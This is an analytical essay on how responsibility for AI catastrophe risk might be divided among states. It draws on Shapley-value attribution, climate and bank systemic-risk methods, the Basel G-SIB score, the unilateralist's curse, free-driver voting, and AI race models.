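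More recent work combines the Shapley value with models of what each agent could do and know. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) distinguishes responsibility before an event from responsibility after it. In one example, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Before anyone acts, guard 3 has two thirds of the responsibility and the other two have a sixth each, because preventing the death takes guard 3 and either of the others. If guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 holds fire, and guard 3 sees this and shoots, guard 3 bears all the responsibility afterwards. A treaty signed before any catastrophe has to use the first kind of responsibility, but the states that signed it might find the second kind more convincing after a catastrophe.

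An agent's share also depends on how the agents would have reacted to one another. Suppose four bystanders come upon three accident victims, each bystander can help one victim, and only the first does. If none of the other three would have helped in any circumstances, Baier and colleagues give each of them a third of the responsibility for the deaths. If the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third's share rises to two thirds, and the shares of the second and fourth fall to a sixth each. By the same logic, a state whose restraint others would copy has a larger share than its own programme alone would give it.

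All these numbers describe causal influence, but blame also depends on other things. Mu and Najib say that they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility, and Baier, Funke and Majumdar avoid the word "blameworthiness". Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley-based methods tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task and ignore what each party should have known. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues that when one person's act makes no difference to a harm, the person's intentions help determine whether it was wrong. A government that ignored its own scientists' warnings and one that had no warnings could have identical Shapley values, and a treaty that used those values to set fines would then punish them equally.

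### Splitting a bill and choosing what to do

An agent deciding what to do should go by its marginal contribution, the difference its own action makes, even though marginal contributions are a poor way to divide a total among agents. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, disagrees, arguing that this approach leads people astray when several agents contribute to a result and that the Shapley value does better. Marginal contributions can indeed sum to more than the whole. In *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a debater wins by two votes to one, so the debater and the two judges who voted in favor are each responsible for the entire victory. But this matters only to someone who has to divide a fixed amount among them, since a judge deciding how to vote needs to know only what the vote will change.

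Another of Parfit's examples shows how acting on shares can lead to a worse outcome. Four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save 50 lives alone. Her share of the 100 is 25 under both the Shapley value and an equal split, which is less than the 50 she could save alone. If she goes elsewhere for that reason, she saves 50 people but the 100 die.

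The same error could lead a treaty to target the wrong state. Suppose accidents coincide and a fund can afford to persuade only one state to stop. Paying B would cut the risk by 5 points, but paying A would not reduce it while B continued, even though A's Shapley value is 2.33 points. When the first system to succeed determines the outcome, A's Shapley value is about 2.3 points, but the risk would rise slightly if A stopped.

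Marginal contributions have to be recalculated whenever a state stops. Once B has stopped, the risk is 5%, and A's marginal contribution rises from zero to 4 points. If A and B stop together, the risk falls by 9 points, although their separate contributions sum to only 5. Negotiators therefore need to know the marginal contribution of each state and of each group of states that might act together.

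A state often has to decide without knowing what the others will do. In the draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew his earlier claim that people must sometimes appeal to the effects of what they do together. He now thought each person need only predict how others will act and choose whatever has the best expected results. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will stop and expects C to carry on, A's stopping has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 points, even though it will probably achieve nothing.

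The Shapley value is also an expected marginal contribution, but it uses a fixed assumption about which other states are already present. It weights every order of arrival equally, so B is absent half the time when A arrives. This even-handedness makes it attractive for splitting a bill, but a government that can see B building data centres has no reason to base its plans on that assumption.

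## How climate scientists and bank regulators measure contributions

Climate scientists divide global warming among countries, and financial economists divide the risk of a banking crisis among banks. Neither harm is a simple sum of separate contributions, so both groups have dealt with the same problem an AI treaty would face, but with much better data than exist for AI risk.

### The Brazilian proposal

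During the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Brazil proposed that countries cut their emissions in proportion to their responsibility for warming. Enting, in *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, saw a political advantage in applying one formula to every country, because it would draw in developing countries as they developed. But negotiators would still have to choose a measure of the greenhouse effect, decide which years of emissions counted, and find a way to divide nonlinear effects among countries. They passed the proposal to a technical advisory body, and the Kyoto Protocol set fixed percentage cuts instead.

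Only the last of those problems matters for AI. If the warming from one country's emissions depends on what other countries have emitted, that country's share of the warming depends on the method used to calculate it. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven methods and found that their results typically differed by up to a few percent. The differences were largest for regions whose emissions had followed an unusual path over time. Other choices, such as which climate model to use and which pollutants to include, had about five times as much effect.

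Those other choices can even change how countries rank. *Perspective Has a Strong Effect on the Calculation of Historical Contributions* (Skeie and colleagues, 2017) concluded that there is "no single correct answer" to how much each country has contributed, and advised researchers to publish a range of results.

### Why methane doesn't add up

Methane absorbs heat radiation only at certain wavelengths, so the more methane there is in the air, the less of that radiation is left for an extra tonne to absorb. The heating effect rises roughly with the square root of the concentration. In 1850, the concentration was about 42% of today's, and a given addition of methane had 55% more effect than it has now (Wheatley 2025, *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*).

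As a rough example, suppose the concentration was 42 in 1850 and is 100 today, and that 58 small countries each added one unit. The square root of the concentration has risen from 6.48 to 10, so there are 3.52 units of heating to divide among them. If one country had emitted nothing, the concentration would be 99 and the heating would be 0.050 units lower. The 58 marginal contributions sum to 2.91, 17% less than the total. If one country had been the only emitter, it would have caused 0.077 units of heating. The 58 stand-alone contributions sum to 4.45, 26% more than the total. The Shapley value gives each country an equal share of 0.061, and these shares sum to 3.52.

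Wheatley did this calculation for real emissions from 1851 to 2022. Some 200 countries have too many possible groups to calculate, so he merged them into 14 blocs, based on the groups in which countries negotiate at climate talks, and treated international shipping and aviation as a fifteenth player. Fifteen players can form 32,767 groups. He ran the calculation in 256 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with observed warming. This made more than eight million combinations, which took 154 hours to compute.

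The table gives some of the results in thousandths of a degree Celsius, leaving out deforestation and other changes in land use.

| Group | Shapley value | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella Group (the United States and other large industrial emitters) | 280 | 271 |
| European Union | 119 | 116 |
| China, India and South Africa | 111 | 110 |
| Economies in transition | 77 | 74 |
| Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay | 39 | 34 |
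| Bolivarian Alliance (a Latin American bloc) | 18 | 16 |
| Shipping and aviation | −10 | −7 |
| All 15 players | 762 | 739 |

Climate researchers use the marginal method, which they call "leave-one-out", more than any other. It leaves 0.023 degrees of warming unassigned. That is only 3.2% of the total, but it equals the warming from about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted. Nearly all of the gap comes from methane. Wheatley estimates that the method understates methane's warming by about 20%, close to the 17% in the rough example.

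The error is small for the Umbrella Group because methane causes only about 18% of its warming. For the Bolivarian Alliance, methane causes 77% of the warming, and the marginal method falls short by 14%. An earlier study by Li and colleagues had closed the gap by raising every country's figure by the same percentage. This corrects the total, but it attributes to industrial countries some of the warming caused by countries with a lot of cattle.

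Uncertainty about the physics is often larger than the difference between the two methods. The figure for China, India and South Africa is 111 give or take 30, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much their sulphur pollution has cooled the planet, while the choice of method changes it by 1. Including deforestation raises their figure to 141, above the European Union's, and raises the figure for Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 39 to 92. A country seeking a smaller share would therefore gain more by disputing which emissions count than by disputing the use of the Shapley value.

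Wheatley also tested a shortcut that averages a country's stand-alone and marginal contributions. For the United States this gives 191.8 instead of 191.1, and for Brazil 26.0 instead of 25.4. The shortcut is attractive for AI because, with ten states, it needs 21 risk estimates instead of 1,023. It works for methane because the square-root curve is smooth, but it fails at a threshold. In the earlier example, where danger begins at 60 units of computing power and states X, Y and Z have 50, 30 and 20, the shortcut assigns half of the risk to X and leaves the other half unassigned.

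Even in the standard example of an additive harm, national shares are simple only for carbon dioxide. Better methods haven't revived Brazil's plan. Skeie and colleagues explain that the plan assumed a global agreement would set countries' targets, whereas under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country chooses its own. Countries can still use the calculated shares to argue that their targets are fair.

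### Dividing the risk of a banking crisis

In 1995 the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings fail because it judged that other banks would be fine, and they were. In September 2008 the American authorities rescued the insurer AIG because they feared its collapse would damage the whole economy. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) uses these cases to introduce systemic risk, the danger that failures will disrupt the financial system as a whole.

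Systemic risk doesn't equal the sum of individual banks' risks. Some losses cancel out because one bank gains when another loses, while others happen together because the banks have lent to the same industries or to one another. Tarashev and colleagues therefore measured the risk of the system first, then used the Shapley value to divide it among the banks. In their model, a bank fails if its assets lose too much value, which depends partly on conditions that affect all banks and partly on chance events that affect only that bank. They measured risk as the average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases.

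A bank's share of the risk grows faster than its size. In one simulated system, a large bank was about five times as big as a small one but had about 18 times the small bank's share of the risk, because losses large enough to count as a crisis rarely occur unless a large bank fails. The three economists later proved a general version of this result in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (2016).

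Shared weaknesses also matter, because banks that fail together do more damage than banks that fail one at a time. When the researchers made half of the banks in a system of 20 more exposed to common conditions, that half's share of the total risk rose from 44% to 60%, and the total itself rose by about 70%. This fits the earlier AI example in which a catastrophe requires two failures.

They also applied the method to 20 real institutions, using market data from the end of 2007. The largest institution contributed most to the risk. But the fourth-largest contributor was one of the smallest institutions and the least exposed to common conditions. It ranked fourth because it was comparatively likely to fail. No single indicator was a satisfactory substitute for the full calculation, so the number of chips a state has may also be a poor measure of its AI risk.

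### One total and two sets of shares

There is more than one reasonable way to define the risk of a group of banks. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) compared two definitions in *Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions*, a draft of the paper that the Bank for International Settlements published in 2010 as *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*. The "contribution" approach identifies the bad outcomes separately for each group. The "participation" approach identifies them once, for the whole system, and measures how much each bank loses in them.

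The example has five small banks, each with 7% of the system, and five large ones, each with 13%. Creditors lose 55% of what a failed bank owes them. The measure of risk here is the loss that the system exceeds only once in a thousand cases.

| How strongly failures coincide | Approach | Small banks' share | Large banks' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | Contribution | 34% | 66% |
| Less | Participation | 0% | 100% |
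| More | Contribution | 28% | 72% |
| More | Participation | 100% | 0% |

When failures coincide less, the once-in-a-thousand loss happens to equal the loss from two large banks failing (2 × 13% × 55%, or 14.3% of the system). Small banks play no part in that event, so the participation approach assigns them no share. When failures coincide more, the loss is 15.4%, which equals the loss from four small banks failing, so the large banks get no share instead. The participation and contribution approaches both satisfy Shapley's axioms and divide the same total. Tarashev and colleagues think participation is right for setting insurance premiums, since an insurer pays out only in the bad event, and contribution is right for safety rules. An AI treaty might need both, with participation shares for a compensation fund and contribution shares for safety duties.

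The draft leaves out domino effects, in which one bank's failure causes another's. Drehmann and Tarashev added them in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks* (2011). If a loan between two banks raises the risk of the system, the participation approach assigns essentially all of the increase to the lender, which bears the loss if the borrower fails. Their version of the contribution approach splits the increase equally between the two. In a study of 20 large banks, they found that a bank's role in the network of loans between banks materially affected its share of the risk.

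Measuring contributions to a danger with a threshold requires another adjustment. In *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*, Garratt, Webber and Willison consider a system that is in danger once total losses pass a critical level. The ordinary Shapley value treats every order of joining as equally likely, but in their method the order in which banks fail depends on what each bank owns and how much capital it has. Realistic orders could also replace random ones for AI, but nobody knows which orders are realistic.

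Shares can also change quickly. Bernardi, Maruotti and Petrella (2018), in *Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence*, tracked the Shapley shares of five American banks and found that the sizes and ranking of the shares changed dramatically during financial crises. Shares calculated in a calm year may therefore be wrong during a crisis, when they matter most.

### What bank regulators do in practice

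The Basel Committee, through which central banks and regulators agree on international banking standards, doesn't use any of these models to decide how much extra capital a bank needs. Capital here means the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021) sets out a score instead, and argues that a set of simple indicators is more robust than the models available. (According to Better Regulation's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023), a version with technical amendments takes effect on 1 January 2027.)

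The score has five categories, each with a weight of 20%:

- size;
- cross-border activity;
- interconnectedness, meaning what the bank owes to and is owed by other financial firms, plus the securities it has issued;
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for other banks to take over services such as processing payments;
- complexity, for example the amount of derivatives the bank holds.

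Regulators score each bank on 13 indicators. For each one, they divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. They average the indicators within each category and then average the five categories, with a few exceptions. For example, the Committee capped the substitutability score at 500 after finding in 2013 that this category affected the results more than it had intended.

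Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 200 for cross-border activity, 200 for interconnectedness, 800 for substitutability and 400 for complexity. The cap cuts the substitutability score to 500, so the average is 320. The bank is therefore in the second of five buckets, according to the thresholds on the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page. Without the cap, its average would be 380 and it would be in the third.

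| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The extra capital is a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are. A bank with three times the weighted assets and three times the score of another might have to hold 2.5% instead of 1%, which is 7.5 times as much extra capital. The steps thus roughly reflect the finding that a bank's share of systemic risk grows faster than its size.

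The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, published its latest list of global systemically important banks on 25 November 2026. The list has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket. BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, and Japan's MUFG moved down from the second to the first. Under the timetable in the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a bank that moves up has about fourteen months to raise the extra capital its new bucket requires. Banks on the list must also plan for how regulators could wind them up in a crisis.

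Each indicator is a bank's share of a total, so the scores add up by construction (apart from the cap), whether or not the danger does. A bank's score can therefore fall because other banks have grown, and when one bank corrects its data, every other bank's score changes slightly.

The Committee also chose to have the score measure only how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The extra capital is meant to make failure less likely at the banks where it would do the most damage. Regulators may override a score in exceptional cases, but they must still consider only the damage. A bank's home regulator needs a stronger justification to request a lower capital requirement than a higher one, because the Committee is setting minimum standards.

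### What a score for states could capture

Wheatley could calculate what any group of countries would have done to the climate because he had a physical model and a temperature record to check it against. Tarashev and colleagues could use balance sheets and market prices to estimate how likely each bank was to fail. Bank regulators had access to such models and still preferred indicators. There is no validated model of the AI risk from a given group of states, and no record of AI catastrophes to build one from. A treaty that measured states' contributions numerically would therefore have to use a score.

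Such a score could measure scale and reach. Inspectors could count a state's advanced chips, test its best models, and estimate how many people in other countries use those models. They could also record whether its companies publish model weights and how much of the world's AI software depends on components made there. Negotiators could copy some of Basel's procedures, such as annual updates, public data, and the stricter standard for a government that wants its own score lowered.

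Measuring damage and ignoring likelihood, as the Basel score does, would be a mistake for the worst AI risks. Damage is a useful way to compare banks, because one bank's failure can do far more harm than another's. But if an AI system takes control of the world, the damage is the same whichever state it came from, so states would differ only in how likely they are to cause it. The Basel approach suits limited accidents better, because a flaw in a system with a billion users would do more harm than the same flaw in a system with a thousand.

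Adding likelihood as one more category wouldn't solve this, because the score averages its categories, whereas risk is a product. The table applies such a score to states A, B and C from the earlier example. As Basel does, it converts each state's chance of building a dangerous system (50%, 25% and 2%) and of then failing to keep it safe (10%, 40% and 50%) into shares of the three states' totals. It then compares the average of each state's two shares with that state's share of the summed stand-alone risks.

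| State | Share of capability | Share of carelessness | Average score | Share of stand-alone risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 10% | 37% | 31% |
| B | 32% | 40% | 36% | 63% |
| C | 3% | 50% | 26% | 6% |

The average rates A the same as B, although B is twice as dangerous, and gives C more than four times its proper share. Multiplying capability by carelessness would give the right answer, but only if inspectors could tell that one state is four times as careless as another, not just more careless.

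No score of this kind could capture how states affect one another. If two states rush to develop AI because each fears the other, neither one's chip count reflects the extra danger. Bank economists can at least see the loans that link two banks, even if they argue about how to split the risk, but nobody records how much one government's AI programme frightens another. A score would also miss thresholds, because it would treat the unit of computing power that makes a catastrophe possible like any other unit.

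Negotiators could reduce the effect of some of these errors by using tiers. Tarashev and colleagues advised regulators not to rely too heavily on exact estimates and suggested sorting institutions into a few buckets, as the Basel Committee now does. In a treaty with three tiers of duties, it wouldn't matter whether a state's share was 31% or 37% as long as both figures fell in the same tier. Tiers wouldn't help with a small, reckless state that could build a dangerous system, because its score might be too low for any tier. The Basel rules let regulators add a bank that scores below the cut-off, but not on the grounds that it is likely to fail. An AI treaty would need to let regulators add a low-scoring state on the grounds that it is likely to cause a catastrophe.

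## The unilateralist's curse among states

A score for each state would also miss a danger that depends on how many states there are. When any one state can take a harmful step alone, the step becomes more likely with each additional state that can take it, even if all of them are careful and want what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, so the temperature drops for everyone.

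The argument assumes that the step has the same value for the world whoever takes it, that nobody knows this value exactly, and that each state acts if its own estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. A single positive estimate is enough for the step to go ahead, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are several. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that something similar happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much. The most optimistic state decides even if no state is selfish or biased towards action and their average estimate is exactly right.

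Suppose a deployment would in fact be harmful, and each of n states has a probability q of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 5% and five states, this is about 23%.

Bostrom and colleagues derive q, the chance that a given state thinks the step worthwhile, from how bad the step is and how much the estimates vary. If errors follow a bell curve and the step's true value is one standard deviation below zero, q is 16%. The chance that at least one state takes the step is then about 50% with four states and 58% with five. If the true value is three standard deviations below zero, the chance with five states is only 0.7%. States that can estimate a danger accurately will therefore seldom take a terrible step by mistake. But estimates of AI risk vary so widely that the true value of even a terrible step might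 be only one standard deviation below zero.

### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Someone who acts for the common good and can take or block a step alone should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

One way to reduce the unilateralist's curse is for states to share data and reasoning until they agree. They may still disagree, as people often do after hearing the same briefing. Sharing can also be dangerous in itself, since a state that discovers how to build a dangerous system can't safely show its rivals the evidence.

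A state could instead correct its own estimate without consulting anyone, by asking what the step is probably worth if every other state has judged it less favourably. A sensible bidder similarly offers less than an item seems to be worth. In a worked example, Bostrom and colleagues find that a lone agent should act if its estimate is above 0, each of two agents if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four if its estimate is above 1. If the step's true value is −1, four states that follow this rule have about a 9% chance of taking it, compared with 50% if they ignore the problem. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* concludes that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideally rational agents could make this correction, but doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

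*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with elected policymakers, on the unilateralist's curse among people who share a goal but have different information. Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates one of these experiments. A prize is in box A or box B, and each player receives a private clue of known reliability. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. In Baldava's rough fit to the data, players in a group of five insist on B when they are about 76% confident in it, and players in a group of fifty when they are about 77% confident. The best threshold rises from about 83% for five players to 97% for fifty. If all fifty players used the 77% threshold, they would open B in more than nine out of ten rounds where the prize was in A. With the best threshold, they would do so in about 6%. The simulation is a student project, so its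 figures are only suggestive, but they give some reason to doubt that people adjust enough for the number of others who could act.

The remaining remedy is to defer to the group when acting, whatever one privately believes ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because it leaves only one judge, though possibly a poor one. A majority vote is better because it uses everyone's information. Where a vote is impossible, each agent could choose to act only if it thinks a majority would approve.

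Voluntary deference has a precedent among scientists. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

Deferring to existing law works less well across borders. If every company obeys its own government, the government that views a step most favourably is the most likely to allow it, so the curse applies to states too.

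The table compares decision rules for five states, assuming that each has a 5% chance of misjudging any step, whether harmful or good, and that their errors are independent.

| Approval needed | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The bottom row shows the opposite curse, in which the most pessimistic state decides. Requiring everyone's consent prevents bad steps but also blocks many good ones, which could include a shared safety measure. Bostrom and colleagues count vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as possible examples of this curse. If a harmful step would be far worse than a missed opportunity, requiring four of five states to agree may be better than requiring three.

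A vote also requires deciding which states can take part. Including only states able to take the step would exclude any that declined to develop the capability because they thought the step was a bad idea, which would bias the vote towards action. Bostrom and colleagues mention an argument for including everyone affected, and another for excluding a nation that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

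### How well the model fits states

Few states can build the most advanced AI systems, which limits the curse. With two states and q = 5%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is just under 10%. But counting states is appropriate only if each government controls what its companies deploy. If four companies in one state each decide for themselves, the chance of a mistaken deployment from that state alone is 18.5%. A regulator with the final say would reduce it to 5%, even if the regulator were no wiser than any one of the companies.

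States' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because their experts read the same research and use similar tests. Suppose each of five states still has a 5% chance of error, and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance that at least one state goes ahead falls from 23% to about 17% if the correlation between any two states' errors is 0.5, and to about 12% if it is 0.8. Leading AI models' forecasting errors have a correlation of roughly 0.8, so governments that took advice from such models might well make similar mistakes.

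If the states' errors are identical, the chance is 5%, as with a single state. There is then no curse, but voting doesn't help either, because all five states would be wrong together and the harmful step would be taken 5% of the time under every rule in the table. Common tests for dangerous systems would therefore make it less likely that one state deploys out of optimism, but if the tests had a flaw, every state might miss it.

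The most serious mismatch is that states don't share a goal. Suppose releasing a model would bring one state 10 units of benefit and the rest of the world 30 units of harm. That state might release it even if everyone agreed on both figures. Sharing information can correct errors, but it can't make a government value foreigners' losses as highly as its own gains. It could even lead to a release if the government had held back because it overestimated its own losses.

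It is often hard to tell whether a state is acting on an honest estimate or on its national interest. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. That argument could have reflected an honest estimate, a national interest, or both. Similarly, a government that calls its AI programme safe might be mistaken about the danger or indifferent to who bears it.

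Rivalry can distort these decisions too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the name "Unilateralist's Curse" for a different effect, in which the actors who most fear catastrophe race hardest because they trust their rivals' safeguards less than their own. This effect doesn't depend on random error, and better estimates of the danger wouldn't necessarily remove it.

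### The free driver

The economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when states have different interests but make no errors. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015), each country prefers a certain amount of geoengineering, which is cheap enough for any country to supply. The total then equals the highest amount that any country prefers. Weitzman calls the country that sets this total the free driver, by analogy with the free rider, who enjoys a benefit that others pay for.

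Suppose five countries with equal populations prefer levels of 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10. The country that prefers 10 is the free driver, and it imposes that level on all of them. Weitzman suggests treating each unit above a country's preferred level as three times as harmful as a unit below it. On that assumption, the best level for the group is 1, and the total harm at level 10 is about five times the total at level 1.

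Weitzman proves that, in his model, a voting rule can select the best level. An increase requires three quarters of the votes, and a decrease requires one quarter. At level 1, three of the five countries (60%) want to go up to 2 and one (20%) wants to go down to 0, so neither change passes. Voting therefore helps with differing interests as well as errors, whereas sharing information helps only with errors. Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost certainly naive, since binding international votes have few precedents.

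Two laboratory experiments support the free-driver prediction for groups. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues put students into groups of six teams. Two teams in each group did best if total production was 2 units, two if it was 6, and two if it was 10. The best total for the whole group was 6, but groups produced 9.8 on average. They earned 82% of the maximum possible, and the teams that wanted 10 accounted for 86% of production.

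Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated the test with 192 students in groups of three and found an average total of 10.01 units. But the student who wanted 10 produced only 6.4 on average, and the other two supplied the rest. A treaty that targeted only the most eager state might therefore overlook other states that helped push the total too high.

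In both experiments, everyone knew what the others wanted and what the effects would be, so the excess came from differing interests, not from the unilateralist's curse.

The free-driver model fits decisions about publishing AI models better than decisions about training them. Training a leading AI model is expensive, so few states can act as free drivers at that stage. Publishing a trained model's weights costs almost nothing, and the government most willing to permit this could expose every other country to the model's misuse.

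### Steps that others can counter

Some decisions by one state are final for every state, such as allowing the release of a model's weights or deploying a system that nobody can recall. Other decisions leave other states time to respond. If a company runs a risky model only on its own servers, they can block the service or press the company's government to shut it down.

The curse is milder when others can reverse a step, though Bostrom and colleagues warn that the harm may come before anyone notices, and that agents who disagree may get into a wasteful tug-of-war. Abatayo and colleagues observed something like this when they let teams cancel one another's production. The average total fell to almost exactly 6, the best level for the group, but groups earned only 34% of what was possible. The total was zero or less in about 23% of rounds and at least 15 in about 16%. These swings reduced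 earnings more than the effort teams spent working against one another did. Cherry and colleagues also found that countermeasures brought the average close to the best level but wasted a great deal of effort. Similarly, the level of AI safety could swing dangerously even if its average looks acceptable.

States can reconsider a decision not to release a model, but they can't undo a release, so the risk of a mistaken release also grows over time. If five states each had a fresh 5% chance of error every year, the chance that at least one would release the model within ten years would be 92%. This figure is much too high because real governments tend to repeat their earlier assessments, but each new review still adds some risk.

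### Is the curse really a curse?

Unilateral action has often turned out well. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought they shouldn't be leaked, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them and revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse may have corrected for too much caution.

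Their reply is plausible but hard to test. A better reason for caution about AI is that the historical record consists of mistakes that humanity survived. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought one or two dozen rabbits from England to Australia, where their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A society can absorb many errors of that size if unilateral action also brings progress, but later successes can't make up for an extinction. The objection is therefore persuasive for ordinary AI products and research, and much weaker for a step that might cause an irreversible catastrophe.

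The simple model treats every state's estimate of risk as equally reliable, but one state may be more optimistic because it has tested its system more thoroughly. If that state deferred to less informed states, it would ignore good evidence. Bostrom and colleagues cite the mathematician Robert Aumann's proof that rational agents who start from the same assumptions, and who all know one another's conclusions, cannot disagree. States rarely meet those conditions, so a lasting disagreement needn't mean that any of them has been careless.

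A state that believes an AI system is safe to deploy can't tell from its own confidence whether it is the best informed or merely the most optimistic. It could let other states' experts examine its safety tests. If they still thought deployment was unsafe, the state would have a reason to doubt its judgment, though perhaps not a conclusive one.

### What an extra decision-maker adds

The total risk depends on how many states are able to act, even when all are equally competent. The table assumes that each has an independent 5% chance of approving a harmful deployment. The third column shows how far the risk would fall if one state lost the ability to act alone.

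| States | Risk if any one can act | Fall if one state drops out | Risk under majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0 points | 5.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 4.5 points | 0.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.1 points | 0.1% |
| 9 | 37.0% | 3.3 points | 0.003% |

These risks nearly add up, as the risks of independent accidents do. Five risks of 5% sum to 25%, while the combined risk is 22.6%. A state's share therefore depends only moderately on how many other states there are.

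Each state should be more careful when more states are able to act. In the example from Bostrom and colleagues, a threshold for acting that is right for a lone state is much too low for one of four states. A state could therefore fall short of its duty without changing its conduct, because others had gained the same capability. Safety standards set by treaty would need to tighten as more states became able to act.

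Under a majority vote, extra states generally reduce the risk, because their independent errors tend to cancel out. Going from three states to five raises the risk from 14.3% to 22.6% if each state can act alone, but lowers it from 0.7% to 0.1% if they vote. A state's contribution to the risk therefore depends on the decision rule as well as on its own judgment.

States can also create new decision-makers. A state that publishes a powerful model, or fails to protect it from theft, might enable a hundred groups to take some further dangerous step. If each group had a 1% chance of wrongly taking that step, independently of the others, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The state's contribution would include much of that risk, even if it never took the step itself.

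## Models in which rivalry makes states less careful

The calculations for the unilateralist's curse took each state's chance of a mistake as given, but rivalry can raise that chance. A state that would test a new system for a year if it were alone might test it for only a month if a rival were close behind. The extra danger is induced risk, meaning risk that one state takes because another's development puts it under pressure. Officials sometimes openly defend giving up caution for speed. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of Defense, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

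### A race to build the first system

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a model that several later ones respond to. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

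Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9, so its score (capability minus safety) is 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.5. The less capable team wins because it is less careful, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 10%. If µ is large, capabilities usually differ so much that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

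How careful teams are also depends on their enmity, e, which measures how much they mind a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case its AI is now less safe. The gain and the loss balance when

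s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, using the paper's formulas with µ = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
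| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
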